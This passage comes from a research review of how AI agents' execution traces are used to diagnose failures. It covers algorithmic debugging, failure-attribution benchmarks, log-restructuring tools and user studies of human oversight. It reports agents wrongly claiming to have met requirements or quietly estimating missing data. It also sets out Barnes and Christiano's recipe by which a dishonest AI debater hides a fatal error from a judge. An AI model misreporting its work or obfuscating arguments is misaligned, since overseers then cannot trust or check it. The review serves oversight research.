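Even a complete node may be too large for a reader to judge. Silva reports that Mercury's debugger, when used on a compiler, once generated a question more than 1,400 lines long. In the price example, the energy average is a single number, but its input is 50 reports of 15,000 tokens each, or 750,000 tokens. To check the 4.1% figure, the reader more or less has to redo the task. Each batch further down the tree still contains 150,000 tokens. ROMA stops splitting a task when the Atomizer classifies it as small enough for the model to do, but it may still be far too large for a person to check.

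Silva estimates the total time for a search as the number of questions multiplied by the average time per answer. The tree reduces the number of questions but can't guarantee that they are easy. Difficult questions seem to have limited the method's use. Caballero and colleagues wrote in 2017 that, despite many attempts at mature tools, algorithmic debugging had yet to move from universities into industry. They attributed this partly to the number and difficulty of the questions, and partly to trees that were slow and used a lot of memory. Agents fit the method's assumptions less well than ordinary programs do, so they may be even harder to debug this way. But some of those problems arose because programmers have limited patience, and an AI reader can answer hundreds of long questions.

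In *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2*, Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer the debugger's questions. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. The model writes its guess at the rule as a program in Prolog, the kind of language for which Shapiro devised the method. An interpreter runs the program and records the inference steps as a tree. If the program gets the example grids wrong, the model searches the tree from the top for suspicious steps and rewrites the corresponding parts of the program.

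With two attempts per puzzle, the system solved 56.67% of the public evaluation set using Gemini-3-Flash and 98.33% using GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting. When Qiu and colleagues removed parts of the system, they found that most of the improvement came from using the traces. This is good evidence that a model can use an execution tree, but the conditions were close to ideal. The examples show which answers are wrong, every step is a formal statement, and the interpreter records the steps as they happen. The scores also measure how many puzzles were solved, not how often the model found the right fault. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that Shapiro's reliable procedure becomes probabilistic when a model makes the judgements.

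### Plausible parts, wrong whole

The main objection is that every node can look right even when the answer is wrong. Suppose that in the price example some companies reported their price rises over one year and others over three, and the Planner ignored the difference. The extracted figures, the averages and the comparison are all correct, but the final answer is wrong. A reader who knows about the different periods can see that the six subtasks are right and the plan at the root is at fault, but a reader who doesn't will find no error.

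Auditors will often be in the second position, because nobody has told them that anything went wrong. Algorithmic debugging starts from a known error and can't narrow the search without one. A correct final answer doesn't show that every node is correct, since, as Silva notes, two errors may cancel out by chance. The auditor of an 85-node tree would therefore have to check all 85. If each node independently has a 99% chance of being correct, there is a 57% chance that at least one is wrong.

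Even a reader who knows that the answer is wrong can't always find the error. This problem came up in research on AI debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The debaters split their claims into smaller claims, and the debate follows one branch at a time. This was meant to let the judge trust a huge argument after seeing only a small part of it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested this with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

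One of their illustrations concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that it is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any factors picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor.

They also give a general recipe in logic for defending a false statement F. The debater chooses a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false. The debater can then use further uncertain statements to split each claim into two, giving four claims, then eight, and so on, with only one false each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each has about a one in a thousand chance of being false.

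If the reader could judge the claims at every level, top-down search would find the false one in at most 20 judgements. But the reader can judge the higher claims no better than chance, so the search is no better than a random walk down the tree. If the reader can judge only the claims at the bottom, the only reliable method is to check them one by one. The low query counts in algorithmic debugging therefore depend on a reader who can judge both the large tasks near the root and the small ones below.

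One reply under the post applies the problem to trees of subtasks. A model may split a question into parts that it can't answer reliably, and it isn't always possible to tell such a tree from a sound one without unpacking all of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that splitting a computation until a person can judge every part may make it far too long to write out, even when the AI's own version is short.

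One reply to the objection is that these arguments look suspicious. Barnes and Christiano concede this for RSA-2048, but they believe they could build arguments indistinguishable from honest ones for all the physics questions they were studying. However, nobody had systematically tested whether other physicists could find the errors. Another reply is that an honest expert could warn the judge about this type of argument. But the expert's reason may be a feeling, acquired over many problems, that the approach gets messy, and a judge without that experience can't check it.

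The problem also arises only when an argument is fragile, so that one false step ruins the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano think that a judge can still trust an argument that would survive several errors, or one small enough to check. An agent could gain some of that robustness by reaching the same result through separate subtasks. Most planners aren't trying to deceive anyone, though a model trained on readers' approval might come to favour plans that merely look convincing.

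The best defense of execution trees is that they already exist in full. A debate judge hopes to avoid reading an enormous argument that nobody has written out, whereas a finished run has a fixed number of nodes, and AI readers can check every one. If obfuscation prevents the reader from relying on only part of the tree, a full check is still possible. The remaining problem is that the AI readers make mistakes. If they are right 90% of the time, a check of all 85 nodes will wrongly flag about eight sound ones and has a one-in-ten chance of missing any particular faulty one.

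## Experiments in which AI models diagnose failures from traces

Researchers can measure how often AI models make mistakes on real traces by testing them on failure attribution, the task of naming the component and step that caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of RLMs, introduced the usual form of this test in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 labelled failures from 127 systems. In each system, several agents with different roles take turns on a question that needs web searches, files or code. Of the failures, 126 come from teams assembled by an algorithm, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team whose logs have up to 130 steps.

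Three experts read the logs and labeled the cause of each failure, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them about 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for its collection, TraceElephant, labeling the step at which failure became inevitable. Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a fact-checking verifier lets it through. The research agent caused the failure under the Who&When rule, but the verifier did under the TraceElephant rule, because the run could still have recovered until then. Before any discussion, the three annotators' agreement was 0.72 on the component responsible and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model that names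 the "wrong" step may therefore have chosen one that some experts would also have chosen.

Who&When was very hard for the models of its time. When GPT-4o read each log in one go, without knowing the correct answer to the original question, it named the right step in 13.5% of the short logs (ten steps or fewer) and 3.5% of the long ones. Random guessing would have scored 19.1% and 4.2%. GPT-4o was much better at naming the responsible agent, scoring 51% and 53%. Newer models are considerably better at naming the step. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 46.4% and 22.4% with the same method.

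### What the agents read

Who&When's logs include each agent's output but not its input, such as its role instructions, the earlier messages it could see and anything the scaffold added to its prompt. If an agent searches for the wrong company, a reader can't tell whether it misread its instructions or was given the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that developers couldn't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the Who&When cases.

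TraceElephant, released in April 2026, includes this missing information. A program placed between each system and its language model copied every request and reply. Of 380 runs, 220 failed: 85 by Captain-Agent (which assembles a new team for each task), 91 by Magentic-One and 44 by SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent, so its planning and tool use are labelled as separate components. Each record has the full input and output of every step, the tool logs, and metadata on the system's design and its agents' roles, prompts and tools.

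Chen and colleagues then hid parts of the record. The reader was GPT-4o, with tools that let it open individual steps:

| Record | Agent-level accuracy | Step-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Without metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Without inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Without either | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The paper describes the improvement in finding the right step as up to 76%, which is the relative increase from 0.17 to 0.30. With the full record, the reader found the right step in 13 more of every hundred failures, but still got the step wrong in about 70.

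Inputs matter most. Hiding them alone lowers the score by 11 points, and hiding the metadata as well lowers it by only two more, presumably because the prompts already describe much of each agent's role. The labels may also make the metadata seem more useful than it is, because they depend on which component was responsible for catching an error, and a reader needs to know the roles to apply that rule.

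These results support complete logging, whichever way an agent recurses. Neither a ROMA tree nor an RLM log would help a reader much if developers kept only the outputs to save space.

### Searching a trace

Algorithmic debugging is meant to let a reader find a fault by checking only a small part of a run. Chen and colleagues tested several ways for a model to search a flat trace. GPT-4o named the right step in 28.1% of cases when it read the whole trace at once, and in 16.7% when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw. With binary search, where the model repeatedly decides which half of the remaining trace contains the mistake, accuracy was 12.9%. The best method that didn't re-run the system let the model open whichever steps it liked, and its accuracy was 30.3%.

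Binary search fails if any of its choices is wrong. A trace of about 24 steps requires four or five choices, so a success rate of 12.9% corresponds to getting each choice right about 60% to 66% of the time, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

This doesn't refute the theory of divide-and-query, because binary search splits a log by time. The first half may end in the middle of a subtask, leaving the reader no result to compare with an instruction. In an execution tree, each part that the reader keeps or discards is a complete task.

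The ranking isn't stable either. On Who&When, also with GPT-4o, binary search found more of the right steps than reading the whole log did. On the short logs, it scored 24.0% against 12.5% when the model knew the correct answer to the question, and 16.6% against 13.5% when it didn't. Chen and colleagues suggest that their longer traces overload a model that reads in increments. That may explain why reading step by step did poorly, but it fits binary search less well, because binary search gives the model less text each round. Binary search may do poorly on longer traces because the cause and its first visible effect more often fall into different halves.

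Causes seem harder to find when they are further from their effects. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, the reader found 52% of the causes that occurred in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. Early mistakes in these runs tend to be bad plans, which cause no visible trouble until later steps fail. An execution tree could help by placing the plan directly above the tasks that came from it, however many steps later they ran. TraceElephant has no such trees, so it can't show whether they would help readers.

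### Text and links

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, August 2026) reports an experiment that separates the text of a record from the links between its steps. The results cover 312 runs of small workflows that update a ticket, a document or an order. Zhu and Pu planted a fault in 216 of the runs, so they know the cause of each failure without relying on annotators.

Suppose a workflow should update order A. One of nine components, such as the planner or the memory, picks a reference to order B. The reference is valid, so no error occurs. Several steps later, another component looks up the reference and a tool updates order B. The final check then finds that the result doesn't match the task. The faulty runs come in matched pairs that have the same task, later steps and final error, and differ only in which component picked the wrong reference.

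Five models read every run in six versions. The first was the full record, the second had the same fields with their contents blanked out, and the third had mainly metadata. The fourth contained only the structure, meaning each event's type, status, parent and dependencies. The last two contained a conservative selection of the fields covered by OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, common standards for logging software and AI applications.

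With the full record, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 named the right step in 97.2% of the faulty runs, GPT-5.5 in 90.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 84.7% and Qwen 3.7 Max in 33.8%. Every model scored zero with the structure alone, and none scored above 0.5% with the other four versions.

The models could often still tell that something had gone wrong. Zhu and Pu measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of faults that were detected. On the structure-only version, F1 ranged from 82.7% to 100%. The lower end is barely better than the 81.8% that comes from calling all 312 runs faulty. The upper end shows that a failed status at the end of a run is enough to detect a failure. With the metadata and the two standard formats, detection was almost perfect, but about 98% of the models' answers named the step where the damage became visible.

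It isn't surprising that bare structure is useless for finding a wrong choice, and nobody has proposed a tree of empty nodes. It is more informative to keep the text and remove the links. Zhu and Pu did this in a second experiment on 216 of the runs, 144 of them faulty. They divided the record into seven kinds of information and hid one kind at a time. These are the results for six of them:

| Hidden information | What it consists of | Step-level accuracy across the five models |
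|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.3% to 100% |
| Decision content | The reference that a component selected | 0% |
| Provenance | The registry that gives each reference's meaning, and retrieved documents | 9.0% to 66.0% |
| Verifier evidence | The expected and actual record | 39.6% to 99.3% |
| Final status | Whether events failed, and any error text | 41.0% to 100% |
| Dependency links | Each event's parent and dependencies, and the sources of stored memories | 56.2% to 100% |
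| Tool inputs and state | Inputs, outputs and changes to stored data | 81.2% to 100% |

The links were among the least useful parts of the record. Qwen scored at least 56.2% without them, compared to 40.3% with the full record. The five models scored between 86.1% and 100% with a much shorter record that left out the links, tool inputs and final status, so Qwen more than doubled its full-record score. The short record contained the decision content, the provenance, the verifier's evidence and the seventh kind of information, identity, which covers the names and roles of the components. When Zhu and Pu removed identity from the short record, the range fell to between 5.6% and 61.8%.

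These results count against the idea that readers most need declared dependencies, but they depend heavily on where Zhu and Pu put the faults. Each fault was a wrong choice that appeared in the text of one step. Once they hid the choices, the two runs in a pair became identical, so no reader could have found the cause in both. The models found fewer than half of the causes because 98.1% of their answers named the later step that looked up the reference. A fault in the dependencies between steps might give the opposite result. For example, if a comparison used an old draft of the averages, the text of every step might look correct, and a reader would need to know which version the comparison had used.

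The workflows are also small, and the events kept their numbers and order in every version. A reader can follow a dozen steps without links more easily than several hundred.

Zhu and Pu repeated part of the work with other failures. In a pilot with 25 faulty runs, where one component accepted evidence it should have questioned, GPT-5.6 Sol found 92% of the causes when it had the full record and none when the decision content was missing. They also gave all five models 218 of the natural failures from TraceElephant. The models named the right step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases, and in no cases when the contents were blank.

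That is far below 97.2%, and the newer models did worse than GPT-4o had in Chen and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that Zhu and Pu cut each input to 3,000 characters. Chen and colleagues had also told GPT-4o the correct answer or the test results. Still, the planted faults were probably much easier to find than natural ones. The test on natural failures compared full text only with no text, so the comparison most relevant to the claim about recursion, full text with and without links, exists only for the planted faults.

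### Runs that no reader could tell apart

If two runs fail for different reasons but have identical visible records, the only justified diagnosis is that the evidence is insufficient. A reader who names one step may be right by luck, but would have given the same answer for the other run.

Zhu and Pu used their matched pairs to test whether models recognise when the evidence doesn't identify a single cause. They hid whatever distinguished the two runs in each pair and checked that the full prompts were identical, character for character. The basic instructions told the models to abstain in such cases. When very little of the record was left, no model named a cause. When the record was as full as it could be without revealing the difference, Claude Opus 5 named a cause in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them.

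Asking the models to rule out alternative causes before answering reduced the first three figures to 0%, 13.9% and 38.9%, but the other two models still named a cause every time. These stricter instructions also made some models too cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer 34.0% of the answerable cases, up from 24.3%.

This is a particular risk with detailed traces, because the models seem to have judged whether the evidence was sufficient partly by how much of it there was. An execution tree with a full set of nodes, timestamps and links looks complete even if it lacks the one field that would identify the cause. A wrong diagnosis wastes an engineer's afternoon, but it may lead an auditor to blame the wrong component or supplier in a report that other people will act on.

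### Rebuilding structure from ordinary logs

Several groups have tried using software to add structure to a log after a run, which, if it works, gives developers a tree without having to build the agent around one. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) converts the logs of coding agents into trees. It first finds the files that record a run and puts the steps into a common format. It then separates steps that only inspect something, such as reading a file, from steps that change the code or its environment. Each change starts a new branch, and steps that only inspect stay on the current branch, so a reader can see what state the code was in at each step. Every node also has a short summary of what the agent intended and what happened.

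Li and colleagues tested CodeTracer on failures by four coding agents. They measured F1 instead of step-level accuracy because the diagnosing model had to find all the faulty steps in a run. Three models scored between 16% and 19% when given the plain logs. With CodeTracer, the same models scored between 46% and 48% and used about half as many tokens.

To see where the gain came from, Li and colleagues added the parts of CodeTracer one at a time. A simple version that let the model explore the log scored about 19%. Putting the steps into a common format raised the score to 28% or 29%, and adding the tree raised it by about 18 more points. This is the largest effect of a tree in these experiments, but there are three reasons to be careful with it.

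First, the summaries came with the tree, and a flat list with the same summaries might have worked nearly as well. Li and colleagues didn't test one. The size of the gain is also slightly uncertain, because their precision and recall figures imply 16 or 17 points if F1 is calculated the same way before and after adding the tree. A more serious problem is that two of their analyses are inconsistent. Their main results put CodeTracer about 27 to 29 points ahead of the simple version, with a smaller lead on harder runs. But a breakdown by length gives leads of only 1.2 points on short runs, 3.8 on medium ones and 5.1 on long ones, which can't average to 27.

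CodeTracer's tree shows which change each step followed, but not which earlier results a step used. In *AGENTTRAILS*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) try to recover these dependencies. Their software looks in the output of each tool call for filenames, web addresses, identifiers and similar strings, and links the call to any later call whose input contains one of them. Shared values and terms are weaker evidence, so the software stores them only as possible links. A language model then proposes corrections, which the software rejects if they would, for instance, make a step depend on a later one. The software labels the three kinds of link separately, so a reader can see which ones rest on an exact match and which a language model proposed.

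In one example, an agent had to calculate a frequency for a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The graph shows several physical constants going into one intermediate value, which is then used in two separate energy calculations that together give the answer. In the log, these steps are scattered among others. AgentTrails can show more here than ROMA's links, which record only that one task waited for another. But a search for matching strings is likely to miss a dependency when an agent rewrites what it read in its own words.

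AgentTrails shows that dependency graphs can be built from some ordinary logs, but it does not yet measure how accurate the graphs are or compare them with a baseline. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct links by hand in ten traces and call their early results promising. Their evaluation is still in progress, so the paper gives no reason yet to trust any particular graph.

### The same log in a different layout

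CodeTracer adds new text along with its tree, so its results can't isolate the effect of the structure. Bakish and colleagues tested structure more directly by giving models the short Who&When logs in raw form and in a version that grouped consecutive steps by the same agent into one block. An ordinary program did the grouping without changing any words.

Step-level accuracy rose from 20.6% to 48.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 19.8% to 45.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. For Opus 5, it rose only from 46.4% to 48.8%, a gain of three logs out of 125. Bakish and colleagues suggest that Opus 5 already infers much of the structure from the raw log. None of the three models got better at naming the responsible agent, and two got slightly worse.

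Grouping steps into blocks may not explain the large gains for the two weaker models. These logs have ten steps at most, and the largest block in each log contained only 1.6 steps on average, so most blocks were single steps. It is hard to see how combining a step or two could double a model's accuracy. A tidier format may have helped more, for example by making it easier to see where one step ended and to keep count. If so, any log with clearly separated and numbered steps would give most of the benefit, including an RLM's log.

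Bakish and colleagues also tried richer structures, including a graph in which a language model notes what each block received and produced, and links a later block to an earlier one if the later block reused something connected with the failure. One log began with a question about the price of sending a DVD to Colombia, but the first step described the task as fixing an error message. The second step described a made-up bug that would explain the message, and the last reported that the bug was gone. The graph links the first step directly to the last.

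With these graphs, Opus 5 found the right step in 52.0% of the logs. This rose to 55.2% (69 of 125 logs, compared with 58 for the raw version) when a model also chose the blocks and another model could move around the graph and look things up in the log. But a model that draws links according to what went wrong has already begun the diagnosis. Part of the improvement probably comes from having several models work on the same problem, which also costs more.

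Adding more structure to a log doesn't always improve diagnosis. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, a system that resembles algorithmic debugging. It divides a log into subtasks, has a model write down what each should have achieved, and then searches for the error from subtasks to agents to single steps. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and no access to the correct answer, CHIEF scored 45.6% on the short logs. This was far above the score with the raw log, but almost the same as the 45.2% that Bakish and colleagues got by grouping the steps. When Bakish and colleagues ran CHIEF's published code with Opus 5, it scored 45.2%, slightly less than Opus 5 scored with the raw log.

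One reason may be that the software has to infer the structure. *AGENTTRAILS* and CHIEF both rely partly on a model's interpretation of the log, and Bakish and colleagues warn that unsupported causal links can mislead the reader. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that rebuilding the structure involves choices that the original trace doesn't settle. A scaffold avoids this problem if it records its links as it runs, as Foldvik recommends. ROMA does this, and the RLM logger does it for the parent of each call.

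Other systems combine structure with so many other changes that the effect of structure can't be isolated. *AgentScope*, the system in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), identified the right step in 28% to 31% of cases, compared with 2% to 4% for a model that read the raw trace once. But it also runs separate checks on parts of the trace and tracks several possible causes at once. In *AgentCompass*, Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a tree from ordinary logs and reported better results than several well-known models, but they used their own company's model to read the tree.

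Removing text from a trace can also help. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a filter that keeps only the steps most likely to matter and enough context to show how they came about. The filter improved all six diagnosis methods tested with it, and raised the best one's score from 41.9% to 50.0%. This fits Zhu and Pu's finding that Qwen did better with a shorter record. A tree may be useful mainly because it lets a reader skip most of the text.

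An experiment on a task other than diagnosis provides some similar evidence. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) showed an agent how to edit presentation slides, using either a flat list of actions or the same actions under named subgoals. On 43 vaguely worded tasks, the agent succeeded in 86.0% with the flat list and 90.7% with the subgoals, a difference of two tasks. The subgoals gave no benefit on precisely worded tasks.

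### Different recursion produces different failures

All these experiments start from a finished run and change only its record. Most of the failed runs came from teams of agents that took turns, or from a single coding agent working through one long sequence of steps. None came from ROMA, λ-RLM or an RLM.

Some of the findings probably carry over. Readers need the text of each decision, the input behind it and the name of the component that made it. Both a ROMA tree and a full RLM log can supply these. ROMA also declares the dependencies between tasks, which an RLM leaves in its code, but the models in Zhu and Pu's experiment managed fairly well without that information. On this evidence, switching on complete logging would do more to make most agents easier to inspect than adopting a fixed scheme for recursion.

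This may not hold for large recursive runs, mainly because of their length. Who&When's longest logs have 130 steps, and in 2025 every method had close to zero accuracy on logs of 93 steps or more. The RLM run on 200 annual reports would have 251 model calls. A tree's index may be much more useful at that size than in a ten-step log, which a capable model can read in full.

The way an agent recurses also affects which mistakes it makes. In TraceElephant, planners and coordinators caused between 18% and 29% of the failures, depending on the system. ROMA has a Planner at every branching and an Aggregator at every merge, so a model has more places to leave something out. An RLM has fewer written plans, but it can write a loop with a faulty condition and run it on every document. Rearranging the log of a single run can't show which of these failures is easier to find, because the log contains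 only one system's mistakes.

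## User studies of people reading traces

People rarely read every line of a log, although an AI model can. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a review of how people use agents' traces, reports that 17 developers normally relied on spot-checking and rough judgement. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), which drew on interviews with 17 developers, found that much of their oversight happened before or during a run instead of afterwards. A display that shows people where to look could therefore help them even if it made little difference to a model.

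Several groups have tested this by showing people the same kind of run in two displays and comparing their answers, speed, and sometimes confidence. The gains were large when people had to find something in the trace but small when they had to decide whether the agent's answer was right.

### Finding something in the trace

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared VibeTrace, a display for coding agents, with the ordinary terminal output of OpenCode, the agent it extends. VibeTrace shows a run as a flow of actions from the user's request to the outcome, gives each subtask or subagent its own card, and marks failed actions in red. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions, five with each display. Each question was about part of a different real run and asked what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused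 it.

Participants got 95% of the questions right with VibeTrace and 76% with the terminal output. They took an average of 44.0 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 99.7 seconds with the terminal output. These differences are large, but the multiple-choice format helped by giving participants four or five possible answers to check. An engineer with a failed run usually doesn't know what to look for. VibeTrace's developers also wrote the questions.

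*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) compared its display with a stronger baseline, the standard dashboard for the open-source agent Hermes, which offered the same categories of information. Eight people had five minutes to get used to each display, and the quiz included directions to the relevant information. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI, taking 90 seconds per question, and 80% with the dashboard, taking 145 seconds. One person scored only 50% with the dashboard, while the other seven averaged about 84%, so the real gain in accuracy may be smaller than the measured one.

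People answered all five types of question faster with AgentGUI, but the difference was statistically significant for only two: how long the agent had spent on each activity, and what files it had produced. AgentGUI has a timeline for the former and one-click file previews for the latter, neither of which is an execution tree. The time saved seems to depend on how well the display suits the question.

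*Atlas* (2026) makes a similar point about chronological logs for researchers who use agents. The logs work well for reviewing a run in order, but comparing distant findings or recovering an abandoned idea takes much more searching. Some researchers had drawn their own tables, dependency graphs and task graphs to answer such questions. In a preliminary study of another display, *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people using a command-line viewer got two of 25 answers right within the time limit. The study's designers warn that their questions may have favoured visual search. An execution tree would similarly do well in a test about which subtask started which, but might not help with questions about time or cost.

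### Explaining a failure

*AgentStepper* reports a harder test, in which its developers asked twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates to explain an agent's behaviour in their own words. Six used the AgentStepper debugger, and six read the raw logs in an ordinary code editor.

In the comprehension task, participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which a coding agent got stuck repeating the same edit. The median score was 67% with the debugger and 64% with the logs. Scores varied widely within both groups, and people who already knew language-model agents well generally did better. With only six people in each group, a three-point gap is no evidence that the debugger helped.

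In two further tasks, participants had 12 minutes to find a bug in the scaffold that had made a run fail. The debugger group succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (60%), and the group with logs in 2 of 12 (17%). The debugger group had only ten attempts because the developers excluded one person who had worked with both agents before. Three of the five people with the debugger found each bug, compared with one of the six with logs. The paper calls the difference statistically significant, but if the debugger made no difference, its group would still lead by at least this much on a single bug about one time in five. Pooling the two bugs gives a stronger result but counts nearly everyone twice.

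One bug shows why the debugger might help more here than with general comprehension. A tool reported changing the code when it hadn't. AgentStepper saves the code after each tool call and displays what changed, so a reader could see that nothing had. It also uses a language model to summarise every event in one sentence. The people with raw logs had neither feature, so the study can't separate the effect of a better layout from that of extra information.

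*DiLLS* (2026) tested a display closer to an execution tree. It has three layers: the plan and its activities, the steps of each action, and the full details of each operation. Summaries describe what happened, and markers show which activities failed. Twelve developers used the display to diagnose failed runs by Magentic-One, the hand-built team of agents that also appears in Who&When. For comparison, each developer diagnosed another run using a chronological log.

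In 20 minutes, participants reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. The advantage was clearest for bad plans and for actions the agents had planned but skipped. To notice a skipped action, a reader has to compare the plan with what came later, and one participant complained of constantly scrolling back and forth in the log to do this. The DiLLS result is the best evidence in these studies that people benefit from a hierarchy, and it fits the finding that AI readers have the most trouble with causes far from their effects.

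Readers also agreed with one another more when they used DiLLS. Three people diagnosed each run with each display. With DiLLS, 58% of the failures they found were reported by all three, compared to 20% with the log. Agreement matters because two auditors should reach the same conclusion from the same record. But people who follow the same markers may agree even if the markers are wrong. The figures also count only the failures that participants reported, which may not be the ones that mattered.

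With enough added help, a display gives people a diagnosis instead of helping them make their own. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) compared raw traces with explanations from a chatbot of the reader's choice and with reports containing a flowchart, a diagnosis and suggested fixes. Ten software developers identified the root cause 42% of the time with the raw trace, 68% with the chatbot and 89% with the report. For ten people in non-technical jobs, the figures were 18%, 52% and 76%.

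The report narrowed the gap between the two groups from 24 points to 13, which is encouraging for auditors who don't write code. But the report contained the answer, so the scores largely measure whether people could understand and repeat it. In a separate check, the software that produced the report miscategorized 6 of 32 failures. The published results don't separate correct reports from incorrect ones, so we can't tell whether readers would notice a wrong diagnosis.

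### Judging whether the agent was right

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with people who didn't know whether a run had gone wrong. The experiments used Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that browses websites and works with files. Each had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people watched the agent work and could step in at any time. They asked it to put a pizza in an online basket, collect tuna recipes and compare the prices of aquarium tickets. Of the 31 attempts that finished without technical problems, 16 produced the wrong result. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and often overlooked small errors that changed the answer. In six of the aquarium runs, for example, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated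 it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct total.

The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a list showing the task's requirements, which of them the agent had met, and the assumptions it had made. Participants judged finished runs, some of which had the wrong answer. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list.

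Each summary came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. But the participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart did mislead people. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, and one wrote that they would have followed a similar process. A node labeled "check the aquarium's ticket prices" looks fine even if the agent read the wrong price. ROMA's tree would have the same weakness for anyone who read only the task descriptions.

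People still needed to see the process. Some found it hard to relate the list of requirements to what the agent had done, and they went back to the original trace more often than with the other summaries. So for the final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the list beside the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four runs with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the runs in each set had the wrong answer.

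Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 (77.1%) with the new display, compared with 35 (72.9%) with the ordinary trace. The paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole improvement came from accepting two more correct answers. When they caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace. This difference is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

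The effect was small partly because participants could use the web, and many did the task themselves. Another reason is that the trace may not contain evidence of the error. An agent may have overlooked a better source or stopped searching too early, and a record of its actions doesn't show what it missed. One participant said of the completeness of a search, "I can't really check that." By contrast, Yan and colleagues wrote their questions from the traces, so a better display could help people find the answers.

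### Confidence without accuracy

The new display in the final experiment also made people more confident when they were wrong. Participants rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7:

| Judgement | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Rejected a correct answer | 1.50 | No cases |

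With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than those who accepted a correct one, and a supervisor could have used that difference to decide which judgements to check again. The difference disappeared with the new display.

When the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display repeated the claim with a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks raised users' confidence. A node marked "complete" in an execution tree could have the same effect if the label means only that the model returned a result.

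The evidence for this harm is thin. It rests on 11 missed errors with each display, and the confidence interval for the increase runs from almost no effect to a very large one. *AgentStepper* offers some indirect support. In its comprehension task, people with the debugger felt significantly more successful than people with logs, though their median score was only three points higher. DiLLS raised confidence from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5, but its readers also reported more failures, so their extra confidence may have been justified.

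*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is evidence on the other side. It tested screens on which people approve or block an agent's next action, including a chronological log and a display organised around the action's consequences. People answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly with the organised display and 76.7% with the log. Their Brier score, which penalises confident wrong answers and is better when lower, was 0.143 with the organised display and 0.164 with the log. Part of that improvement may reflect the extra correct answers, and the difference in comprehension could be due to chance. There was no sign that the organised display made people overconfident.

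The same study found a larger difference between having a log and not having one. With a conventional approval screen, people understood 57.1% of what the researchers asked about and approved 55% of unsafe actions, taking a median of 16.3 seconds. With the chronological log, they approved 32.5% of unsafe actions and took a median of 38.6 seconds. Recording the relevant information seems to matter more than how it is arranged, for people as for AI readers.

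People are also often overconfident without any special display. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write programs with a coding agent that sometimes introduced an error. Participants readily noticed errors that made an automatic check fail, but when the checks passed, they missed the error in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

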